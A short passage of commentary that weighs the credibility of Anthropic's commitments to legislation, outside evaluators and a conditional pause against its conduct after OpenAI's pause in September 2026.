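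Anthropic's support for legislation counts in its favour only if it keeps supporting specific rules that would delay its own models. Similarly, the evaluators will provide stronger evidence if they can publish findings the company dislikes.

OpenAI's pause in September 2026 came closest to testing the June offer. Anthropic kept selling Opus 5.5 and released two new models in November. This broke no promise, because Google and others had not stopped and no outside body had verified OpenAI's pause. A much better test would be Anthropic having to decide, while in the lead, whether to join a pause by both OpenAI and Google that evaluators were watching.
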